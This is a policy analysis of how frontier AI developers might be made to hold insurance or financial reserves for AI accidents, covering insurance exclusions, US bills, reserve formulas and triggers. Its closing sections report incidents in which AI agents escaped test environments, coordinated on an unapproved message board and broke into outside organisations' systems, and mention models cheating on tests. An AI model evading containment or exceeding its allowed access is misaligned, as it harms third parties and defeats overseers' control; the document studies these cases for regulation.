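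The market for AI insurance may grow. Semafor compares AI with cybersecurity in the 2010s, when insurers had little historical data and suffered heavy losses. They responded by raising premiums, narrowing their cover and building better models of the risk. Insurers may be able to adapt to ordinary AI accidents in the same way, because these happen often enough to learn from. This is much less likely to work for a $200 billion accident, because the first one could bankrupt insurers before they had a chance to adapt.

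Outsiders can learn something about a developer from even a small insurance policy. Insurers often decide whether to cover an AI system by simulating how often it makes errors, which amounts to a partial audit. Shavell's work suggests that this kind of observation allows insurance to encourage care. But an insurer with $50 million at stake will not spend much on inspecting a company worth $1 trillion, and it has no financial reason to worry about losses above the policy's limit.

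### Insurers are also writing AI out of ordinary policies

A hospital whose records system fails because of an AI agent might first claim on its own insurance. Most policies don't mention AI, so whether they cover such a loss depends on their general wording. Insurers call any cover under such a policy *silent*. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers currently cover is silent.

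Insurers are adding clauses that exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others, including for AI agents. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

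That figure overstates how much cover has disappeared so far, because an insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it. AIG, for example, automatically adopts Verisk's standard forms. But in November 2025 it told the Financial Times that it had no plans to use the AI exclusions, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in America, because many businesses will avoid anything they cannot insure. That description seems premature while most AI risk is still covered by policies that don't mention AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told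 leading insurers that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if they impose AI exclusions.

The effect of an insurance exclusion can depend heavily on its wording. A clause that excludes claims "for" an AI error is fairly narrow, but one that excludes any claim "arising out of" AI-generated output could bar coverage for a loss with only an incidental link to AI. Special AI policies don't always cover these losses, since some exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control what a model does, so a strict insurer could try to classify most advanced models as black boxes.

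These exclusions strengthen the case for a reserve. If a hospital's insurer pays for the damage, the patients receive money even when the developer cannot pay, and the insurer can seek repayment from the developer later. If the insurer excludes AI losses, the patients depend on the hospital's own funds and whatever they can recover from the developer.

Insurance for executives may backfire. Leading AI companies have promised to improve their internal controls under a voluntary agreement with the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurance could help enforce this agreement. He argued that an insurer could, in some circumstances, refuse to cover executives' personal liability for a safety problem that staff had already reported internally. That would give executives a reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage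 staff from reporting them in writing, much as lawyers in Schwarcz and Wolff's study did after data breaches.

### The American laws and bills

The frontier AI laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) centre on disclosure rather than developers' finances. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but these don't compensate anyone harmed by a developer's model.

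AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A reserve formula would have the same problem, since a percentage chosen for today's models could be badly wrong within two years. Incident reports might eventually help by giving regulators and insurers some of the loss data they now lack.

The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create federal oversight of the most advanced models. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), large developers would have to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire auditors licensed by the Department of Commerce. None of these duties involves setting money aside for victims.

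Anthropic's draft federal bill is similar. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, it would require developers to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators. Evaluators would have to report certain imminent dangers to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of finding them. The summary mentions no insurance, bond or reserve. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A state law requiring a reserve does not clearly fall into any of those categories, but a developer could argue that it does if the reserve depended on an outside evaluation.

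Both bills would let outsiders regularly examine a developer's precautions. An insurer needs such access to set a fair premium, and a regulator would need it to reduce the reserve of a developer that adds safeguards. If either bill passed, Congress could later add a financial requirement without creating a new inspection system.

### Strict liability without any money behind it

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, is the most demanding of these proposals on liability. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, and developers could not argue in their defense that the model had acted autonomously.

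The bill does not require developers to hold insurance, a bond or a reserve. This is surprising, because one of its stated findings is that the harm could be too large for any victim or business customer to absorb or insure against. The bill shifts this cost to the developer without ensuring that the developer can pay it, so the judgment-proof problem remains.

Two provisions would reduce the problem. Liability would be *joint and several*, so a victim could recover the full amount from any frontier developer that helped to cause the harm. Suppose a start-up that counts as a frontier developer adapts a much richer developer's model, and the result causes $3 billion of damage. If both companies are responsible, victims could collect everything from the richer company, which could then try to recover a share from the start-up. Joint liability would not help victims if the start-up had built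 its model alone.

The bill would also make parent companies liable if they manage a model's development from day to day. A large developer could not avoid liability just by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. But a parent that left day-to-day development decisions to the subsidiary's managers might avoid liability, and investors who stayed out of those decisions would avoid it.

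Another provision of the bill could make it harder for developers to pay. It cancels any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act, evidently to stop developers from passing the cost to their customers. Read literally, it would also cancel developers' liability insurance, since an insurer promises to indemnify the developer. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, but any state that adopted the bill should add an exception for insurance.

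### Two attempts to require cover

In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a draft regulation that would have made the operators of "high-risk" AI systems strictly liable and required them to have liability insurance. An operator could be the business running the system or the company providing its back-end support, so the rules could have applied to a developer that kept control of its model after selling it.

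The draft limited compensation for each accident to €2 million for death or injury, even if several people were harmed, and €1 million for damage to property and certain other losses. Caps like these make insurance much easier to buy, because an insurer knows the most it could have to pay, but they leave most of the cost of a large accident with the victims. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's bill doesn't cap damages or require insurance.

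The draft never became law. The Parliament cannot formally propose legislation, so it had to ask the European Commission to do so. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have helped victims prove their claims, but it left compulsory insurance for a later review. In 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

California does require financial cover for one kind of AI. Under its autonomous vehicle law, a manufacturer must have $5 million of cover, through insurance, a surety bond or proof that it can insure itself, before it tests a self-driving car on public roads. The requirement applies to testing because a test on a public road endangers people who never agreed to take part. Tests of AI agents can also affect outsiders. Anthropic discloses that models have got around the network restrictions meant to contain them.

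Five million dollars is plausible for a car crash, because motor insurers have plenty of data on crashes and one car can hit only a limited number of people. It would be a poor guide for a frontier model, because thousands of copies can run at once and share the same flaw. California also sets the same sum whether a manufacturer tests one car or hundreds.

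## How would a reserve tied to a model's risk be calculated?

Two proposals from 2026 are detailed enough to test with example figures. Both borrow from banking rules that require banks with riskier loans to hold more capital. One would charge developers a percentage of their revenue. The other scores a model on its computing power, autonomy and reach, but a high score leads mostly to restrictions on the model rather than a payment.

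### A percentage of revenue

The revenue formula is only a sketch that a former investment-bank trader, now working on explainable AI, posted on an internet forum. It applies to *token revenue*, the money customers pay for the text a model reads and writes, which companies bill in word fragments called tokens. The rate depends on the model's tier. It is 1% to 3% for Tier 1, which covers narrow models whose outputs can mostly be checked by formal proof. It is 5% to 10% for Tier 2, which covers general models that have passed standard evaluations and robust outside testing. It is 20% to 35% or more for Tier 3, which covers highly capable models that can act on their own and whose reasoning nobody can verify.

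Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year in token revenue, 70% of it from tier 3 models. At the midpoint of each range, the reserve is about $8.5 billion.

| Tier | Token revenue | Midpoint rate | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $28 billion | 27.5% | $7.7 billion |
| 2 | $10 billion | 7.5% | $750 million |
| 1 | $2 billion | 2% | $40 million |

If the developer got all its tier 3 models relabelled as tier 2, its reserve would fall by $5.6 billion, to $2.9 billion. At a carrying cost of 8 percentage points, the developer would save about $450 million a year.

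This gap is meant to be large so that developers make their models easier to verify before selling them widely. But a developer would gain as much from winning an argument about definitions as from improving its model. A model can pass outside tests, as tier 2 requires, and still act autonomously for reasons that nobody can verify, as in tier 3. Many of today's leading models probably fit both descriptions. Under the proposal, independent researchers would do the measuring, but they would still need a rule for models that fit both tiers.

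A forum commenter objected that banks hold capital because their lending directly exposes the economy to financial losses, whereas people who worry about AI mostly fear extinction or the loss of livelihoods. The author agreed that these harms matter more than financial ones, but replied that policymakers can control money. The author also doubted that fines would work as well, because companies would not save for them in advance. The commenter is right about extinction, but the objection is much weaker for an accident like the one at Halden's hospitals.

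Bank capital is not a deposit at the central bank, although the post describes it that way. A developer that had just raised tens of billions of dollars from shareholders could therefore meet an $8.5 billion capital requirement without setting aside any cash. For the formula to protect victims, the rule would have to require a trust or a guarantee.

Revenue is easy to audit but a poor measure of danger. A model that a developer uses only internally has no token revenue, so its reserve is zero. The same is true of free use and of a model whose *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free for anyone to download. If a developer halves its prices and customers use the model twice as much, there are twice as many chances for an accident, but the reserve stays the same. The author expects the reserve for an opaque model to grow faster than revenue as the model becomes more capable,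 but that can happen only if the percentage also rises.

### Scoring compute, autonomy and reach

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, concentrates on the internal models that a revenue formula misses. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and few rules cover that stage. Mehta's main measure, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

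compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model. Because the formula multiplies these factors, a powerful model isolated from users and other systems would score almost zero. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum for the reach of highly capable models.

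Another measure counts the hours experts have spent *red-teaming* the model, or attacking it to find out how it fails. Each hour counts for less if the tester is not independent or has limited access. The access weight is 1.0 for an hour with full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for an hour with only the public interface. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. Finally, an alignment robustness score between 0 and 1 measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long tasks.

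Mehta applies this method to a hypothetical Model X, a research agent that about 400 of its developer's researchers use. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, but the developer has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so the true value could be from 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because it can write to a software pipeline that feeds other systems.

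The best estimate of compute-at-risk is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta instead uses the top of each range, which gives about 6.4 × 10^25 and puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. A developer that withholds information can therefore face a larger reserve. Mehta attributes the result to partial disclosure, but disclosing the tools would not be enough to move Model X to a lower tier. With autonomy fixed at 0.70 and reach still at 0.25, the score would be 5.25 × 10^25, just inside the strictest tier. The developer would also have to narrow the uncertainty about reach.

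Testers have spent 1,680 hours on Model X, but only 588 count after weighting. The developer's own team did 1,200 hours with full access, which count as 360 because the team has an independence weight of 0.3. Outside contractors did 400 hours, which count as 196. A national AI safety institute did 80 hours through an interface with limited access, which count as 32. The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The developer's team would need almost 1,400 more hours to make up the difference, but the institute could do it in 412 if the developer gave it full access. This gives the developer a reason to grant that access, which is useful because developers often give outside testers less access than their own staff.

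Model X also has a robustness score of 0.62, below the required 0.75, because it behaves less reliably on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Mehta's system would therefore restrict its network access and suspend its ability to write to the software pipeline until an independent audit. The developer could not give it more users or tools and would have to arrange an independent evaluation before anyone reconsidered its tier.

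### Turning the score into money

The measures Mehta calls "buffers" are mostly controls, time and audits, plus a larger budget for safety. None of them sets aside money for victims. To convert them into a conditional reserve, a regulator would have to choose a price for each unit of risk.

Suppose it wanted $5 billion for a model at the bottom of the strictest tier. The rate would then be $1 per 10^16 operations of compute-at-risk. Model X would need a reserve of about $6.4 billion on the cautious estimate and $3.2 billion on the best estimate, so resolving the uncertainty could cut the developer's reserve by up to $3.2 billion. If the developer released the model so widely that its reach rose to 1, the reserve would be $21 billion, even with autonomy fixed at 0.70.

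These sums are less precise than they look because nobody knows whether twice the compute-at-risk means twice the damage. A model might need only modest reach to shut down one hospital group. The scale is also relative, so if a rival releases a far more autonomous system, Model X's autonomy score and reserve would fall even though Model X is just as likely to harm a hospital as before. A relative scale may be acceptable for deciding which models to inspect first, but a regulator would need a fixed one for compensating victims.

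Raising the reserve for a lack of testing is harder still. If the regulator increased Model X's reserve in proportion to its shortfall in testing hours, the reserve would rise from $6.4 billion to $10.8 billion. Each missing hour would tie up nearly $11 million, so the developer would want to buy hours as quickly as possible, even if the testers were unlikely to find anything. Mehta's suggestion to give less credit for hours that repeat earlier tests would help, but a modest reduction in the reserve for good testing seems safer than such a large penalty.

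Mehta acknowledges that nobody can audit a model's capability the way an accountant checks a balance sheet. The measures are estimates built on other estimates and could give false assurance, so Mehta proposes testing them in trials before relying on them. This uncertainty is a good reason to begin with controls, because a regulator can lift a mistaken restriction the next day, but a developer that has moved $6 billion into trust may already have cancelled a project to pay for it. Any eventual reserve should supplement the controls rather than replace them.

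### What else could the regulator measure?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses several criteria for deciding which developers a law should cover, including the cost of a model's computing power, its performance on tests of skills such as finding software flaws, and its number of commercial users. Any of these could also help set the size of a reserve.

A developer knows how much computing power it used to train a model before releasing it, and this measure also covers internal and free models. But a reserve based only on compute would ignore safeguards. Two developers that used the same amount would owe the same reserve, even if one spent $60 million a year on monitoring and the other spent nothing. The EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.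 *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that, read without qualification, the Act would treat any of the most advanced models as a systemic risk even if it had near-perfect guardrails. The paper argues that the law must also require evidence of actual systemic risk.

Setting a reserve equal to a model's expected loss would reward safeguards, but the reserve would be too small for a single company. Suppose that each year a model has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage, a 1% chance of causing $5 billion and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $200 billion. The expected loss is $10 million plus $50 million plus $20 million, or $80 million, which would not cover even the smallest of these accidents. An insurer can pool expected losses across many customers, but a developer with its own reserve has only its own money.

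The estimates are also weak. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models the expected yearly harm worldwide from several kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. It relies on experts' judgements about how much AI helps attackers, but suitable experts are scarce. Human experts supplied these judgements for only one of its risk models, which covers ransomware, and language models supplied them for the others. On ransomware, the language models' answers were similar enough to the experts' to be tentatively promising. Still, a regulator should not let a developer's own model help set that developer's reserve. The regulator would also have to divide the worldwide harm among developers and account for some attackers who would have caused harm without AI.

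There is no agreed method for making such estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 call on developers to assess serious risks but leave most of the method's details undefined. Two developers with similar models could therefore reach very different estimates. Such differences are much less tolerable when billions of dollars in reserves depend on the estimates than when developers only have to publish them.

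Trout accepts that insurers will find it hard to price one developer's risk, but points out that a government agency would too. He thinks even crude estimates could help, because developers have reasons to play down future catastrophes. Insurers can also refuse cover unless the customer takes a particular precaution, as some cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. A regulator could similarly reduce a developer's reserve if it adopts specific safeguards, without estimating how much each one lowers the risk.

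*Maximum probable loss* is the largest loss whose probability is at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one in 1,000, the model in the example would need a reserve of $5 billion, and with one in 10,000, it would need $200 billion. Maximum probable loss is a better base for the reserve than expected loss because it refers to an accident the reserve might have to pay for. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes the related point that policymakers may prefer to know the probability of harm above a certain amount. But the choice of threshold is largely political, and here it changes the reserve by a factor of 40.

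| Base | Can the regulator know it before release? | Does it cover internal and free models? | Does it fall when safeguards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Only as a forecast | No | Only if the rate falls |
| Compute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected loss | Very roughly | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum probable loss | Very roughly | Yes | Yes, if the worst accidents become unlikely enough |

### How the United States does it for rockets

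American rocket companies already work under a rule of this kind. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss for a launch and requires the company to prove that it can pay that amount. Under eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, the calculation includes any loss to members of the public with a probability of at least one in ten million, and any loss to government property with a probability of at least one in 100,000. The FAA must set the amount within 90 days of receiving all the information it needs, and it can change the amount before the activity ends if it learns something new.

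The FAA's *Financial Responsibility* page warns that the maximum probable loss is not the maximum possible loss. A company can prove it has the money by setting aside reserves, paying into escrow or buying insurance, and most buy insurance. The insurer must still pay if the company goes bankrupt or stops paying its premiums, which protects victims better than the waste rules do.

The required sums are modest. They are often around $100 million, according to the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a report by a committee from the aerospace and aviation industries. The committee wanted to keep valuing each casualty at $3 million, so $100 million would cover about 33 casualties if there were no property damage. It considered requirements of $300 million to $400 million unreasonable and probably unachievable across the industry. It also wanted to loosen the probability threshold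 to one in a million, which would remove the rarest accidents from the calculation.

The committee complained that companies cannot see how the FAA reaches its figures. The agency had refused to give the committee full access to reports from the contractor whose software it uses. The committee argued that companies able to run the calculation themselves could choose safer designs and launch sites, and so reduce the sum. This is a good argument for publishing an AI formula too, although companies could use it to look for favourable assumptions. Mehta notes that banks have done this with their own risk models. In response, the latest international banking rules require a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. An AI regulator could set a similar floor.

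The FAA can estimate losses from a rocket launch more easily than an AI regulator could estimate losses from a model. Since 2016 it has used the insurance industry's method of simulating tens of thousands of possible accidents. Engineers know roughly how a rocket breaks up and how many people live under its path. Nobody can simulate what criminals will do with a new AI model nearly as well, so a claim that some AI accident has a one-in-ten-million chance would be little more than a guess.

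The launch rules also limit the required cover to $500 million, or to the most that insurers worldwide will sell at a reasonable cost if that is less. For licensed launches, the government may pay claims above the required cover, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. Limiting an AI reserve to what insurers will sell would be a mistake, because they sell so little cover to AI developers. OpenAI was reported to have at most $300 million in cover, and the reserve might fall to around that amount.

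A more practical version for AI would use a few published accident scenarios, such as an agent shutting down several hospital groups or a model helping criminals disable a payment system. The regulator could sort models into classes partly by compute and autonomy. For each class, it would estimate the cost of the worst scenario it considered reasonably likely, then require a fixed sum, with set discounts for proven safeguards. It would still have to judge probabilities roughly, but it would not have to claim it could tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten-million chance.

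### When would the developer get its money back?

A rocket launch has a fairly clear end, but an AI model may stay in use for years, and its classification may change during that time. Cover for an orbital launch must last until at least 30 days after the engines ignite or the payload separates, whichever is later. The company cannot reduce its cover early without the FAA's express approval.

Suppose a tier 3 model in the revenue proposal earns $10 billion a year and has a reserve of $2.75 billion. New safeguards then move it to tier 2, where the reserve is $750 million. If the developer took back the other $2 billion at once, the money might be gone before a hospital discovered that the model had corrupted its records before the safeguards were added. It would be better to apply the lower rate only to future use and keep the $2 billion in trust until most claims from the earlier period have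 had time to appear.

Whether a developer gets money back should also depend on why the model's score fell. If new tests show that the model was never as dangerous as the regulator thought, the developer has a good case for getting its money back sooner. If the model has moved down only because a rival's model is more autonomous, as could happen with Mehta's relative scale, the developer should get nothing back. Mehta would also recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes, which makes sense for controls. With a cash reserve, however, a developer could disconnect a model just before the calculation and reconnect it afterwards, so the lower score should have to last for some time before the developer gets any money back.

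Models with downloadable weights need a much longer *tail*, the period for which the reserve must stay in place after the developer stops offering the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep running their copies and remove the safeguards. Similarly, under the launch rules, if a spacecraft fails to return and stays in orbit, its cover must continue until the FAA determines that the remaining risk to the public is small enough.

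A reserve for downloadable weights might have to be held until defenders had fixed most of the software flaws the model could exploit. Keeping $1 billion in trust for ten years could cost the developer $800 million, a heavy burden for a model it gives away. The regulator would also have to decide who pays when somebody else modifies the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that rules must address such derivative models to be proportionate. The person who made the changes may have no money, even if charging only them would seem fair. The original developer's reserve could cover harm from abilities the model already had at release, including those its safeguards were meant to block.

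### California's proposal to reserve research for safety

California state senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. The bill would not create a conditional reserve, and KALW does not give the percentage. KALW's headline describes the bill as still to come, while the article describes it as already introduced. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reported that in late October 2026 California lawmakers were still promising a package of AI bills for when they returned to session.

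Suppose the share were 10% and a developer spent $10 billion a year on research. It would have to spend $1 billion on safety, but that money would go to salaries and computing, so a hospital could not claim any of it after an accident, though the research might prevent the accident. It would again be hard to decide what counts as safety work, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A developer could meet the target by reclassifying work it was already doing.

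The bill could still work well alongside a reserve. A minimum share would make it harder for a developer to fund its reserve by cutting safety research, as long as the verifiers could tell which research was really about safety.

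## What should trip the requirement, and who decides?

A test must trigger the reserve requirement before a formula can set the reserve's size. The test could be based on the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company, the model's abilities, the harm it has done, or a near miss. These options differ in how early a developer must set money aside and in how it could avoid doing so.

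### Computing power and company size

A trigger based on computing power can apply before a model is finished. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. A reserve with the same trigger could be fully funded before the model has any customers. The developer counts the operations itself, but it would struggle to hide a large error because it is billed for chips, electricity and rented servers.

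It is easier for a developer to stay just below the threshold than to lie about crossing it. The developer can stop training early or find a more efficient method. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek would fall below California's threshold, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

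SB 53 counts the computing power used in a model's original training and later fine-tuning, but not *test-time compute*, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says test-time compute has become more important. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents mainly responsible were using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. A model can therefore be much more dangerous when it uses more test-time compute, even if its training compute hasn't changed.

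Company size is easier to check, and because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, a developer can't get under the revenue threshold by splitting itself in two. But the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that earned little in 2026 and passed $500 million in March 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. A laboratory with a powerful model and no customers might never count, unless the law also had a test based on research spending, as Anthropic proposes.

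Compute and revenue can help a regulator decide which companies to examine, but neither is a good enough guide to danger to justify making every large developer reserve the same sum.

### What the model can do

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a level above "High" called "Critical". A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

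On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had not finished testing, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so. The company released it two days later with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

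A reserve triggered by the confirmed label would have fallen due only two days before the release. If OpenAI could have paid in quarterly instalments, as Halden did, the trust would have held a quarter of the money at launch. The trigger would also have come after OpenAI had spent weeks working internally on a model it already suspected could attack well-protected systems.

The wording leaves room for argument. OpenAI's published examples of expert testing cover one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, and it also published benchmark results. OpenAI reasonably concluded that this was enough. A developer with billions of dollars at stake could have argued that two products are not "many" systems and asked for another three months of tests.

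### How much harm is enough?

Several laws and bills already define serious harm from AI, but none uses its definition to require a reserve. The Future of Life Institute's AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (the ARCH Act) applies its definition to harm that has happened, while Anthropic's draft bill, according to Baker Botts's summary, applies similar figures to harm that might happen soon.

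| Text | People | Damage | Other conditions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model bill) | 100 deaths, or 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, in one event or over 12 months | More than $1 billion of property damage over 12 months | Significant disruption of critical infrastructure is enough by itself | The developer is strictly liable |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 | The same kind of risk of more than $1 billion | The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | The Department of Commerce may ask a judge to halt the model |
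| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 in one incident | The same kind of risk of more than $1 billion in one incident | The model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evade control | Large developers must publish how they manage the risk |
| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Any death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Some deception of the developer counts even without a victim | The developer must report it within 15 days |

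The figures are similar but would give different results. If one developer's models caused three separate accidents in a year, each killing 40 people, the total of 120 would pass the ARCH Act's line, but no single accident would reach the figure in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. One accident that killed 60 people would pass the SB 53 figure but fall short of the ARCH Act's 100 deaths. The yearly total is better for a reserve because a developer can't lower it by arguing that one accident was several.

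Halden's hospital accident, with $90 million of claims, would fall far below every $1 billion threshold. Whether it counted under the ARCH Act would probably depend on whether a single hospital group qualifies as critical infrastructure.

A trigger based on actual harm is the hardest for a developer to trip unnoticed, but it is also the slowest to take effect. Someone first has to add up the losses and show that the model caused them, which could take years in court. By then the developer may already be short of money. Bank bonds that convert into shares after losses, and pandemic bonds that pay out after a set number of deaths, also depend on figures that can arrive too late.

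### Three events from 2026

Astra's designation was a warning about ability, and nobody had reported any harm from the model. The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, was an actual intrusion that happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. Agents got out of the isolated test environment, entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained limited private data while looking for answers to the test. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a hack lasting several days that agents coordinated on an unapproved message board.

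OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, starting on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It told the organisations on 27 July. The earliest case dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

The table applies each possible trigger to these events, assuming the rule has no exemption for testing. An exemption like the one in Halden's case might have excused the last two.

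| Trigger | Astra's designation | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | Probably yes, during training | Probably yes, during training | Probably yes, during training |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes, long before | Yes, long before | Yes, long before |
| Critical cyber level | 1 September, or 7 August if doubt is enough | No | Unclear, because Anthropic uses its own levels |
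| $1 billion of actual harm | No | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| SB 53 critical safety incident | No | Arguable, on 19 or 20 July | Probably not |
| Near miss | No | 19 July, or perhaps late May | 24 July |

Apparently, none of the three would have met a $1 billion harm trigger. Baker Botts note that the incidents that leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused no damage on that scale and no widespread deaths. Anthropic's draft bill, which is triggered by risk instead of loss, might have applied to Astra in August. OpenAI would presumably have replied that its safeguards kept the risk below the threshold.

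SB 53's definition does not clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody was hurt, so the break-in could probably qualify only under the clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The agents did get around the controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they used deception. The clause excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not disobedience. In Anthropic's cases deception seems less likely, because the models mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation.

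The capability trigger can miss the model that causes the harm. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it classed as Critical, had no part in the break-in. An internal research model that OpenAI had never classed as Critical did most of the damage. A reserve based only on the Critical label would have required OpenAI to set aside money for Astra, which had no known victims, but not for the model that had just broken into another company.

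### Would a near-miss trigger make developers look away?

A near miss would have been the most informative trigger for both sets of break-ins, because it concerns something a model actually did. But the developer usually learns of a near miss first, and a large charge would give developers a reason not to look for them.

Anthropic did not have to search its old test records in July. If each near miss had added $1 billion to its reserve, finding three cases would have cost it $240 million a year, at a carrying cost of 8 percentage points. Some companies would still search under such a rule, but it is badly designed because it makes more diligent companies pay more.

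A law could require a much larger reserve for a near miss that a developer conceals than for one it reports. If a reported near miss adds $1 billion to the reserve and outsiders discover one hidden case in ten, a concealed one must add more than $10 billion when discovered before reporting is cheaper. The multiple can be much lower when the victim is likely to notice. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its own agents. A reserve law would also benefit from letting members of the public report incidents, as SB 53 does.

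A regulator also has to decide when a company "knows" something. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. The break-in at Hugging Face began about a week later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

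Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in, if the late-May signs had counted as discovery, but not until 3 August if discovery came only on 19 July. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, handles this uncertainty better. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a developer has 72 hours to report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company could not then delay the deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion, though it could still do so by failing to collect the facts.

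The definition of a near miss must also exclude trivial misbehaviour. Models often cheat on tests harmlessly, for example by finding the answer on a public website, and a law that counted every case would overwhelm the regulator with reports. A workable criterion might be whether a model entered an outside system without permission. That would have covered both companies' break-ins, and the system's owner could help confirm the entry. It would not cover a criminal's failed attempt to build a weapon with a model's help, so the law would need a separate criterion for misuse.

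After a near miss, the regulator could require an outside evaluator to reclassify the model, and change the reserve only if the model's class changed. Developers would then have less incentive to hide an incident than if it led directly to a payment. This rule would also have sent the internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in to an evaluator.

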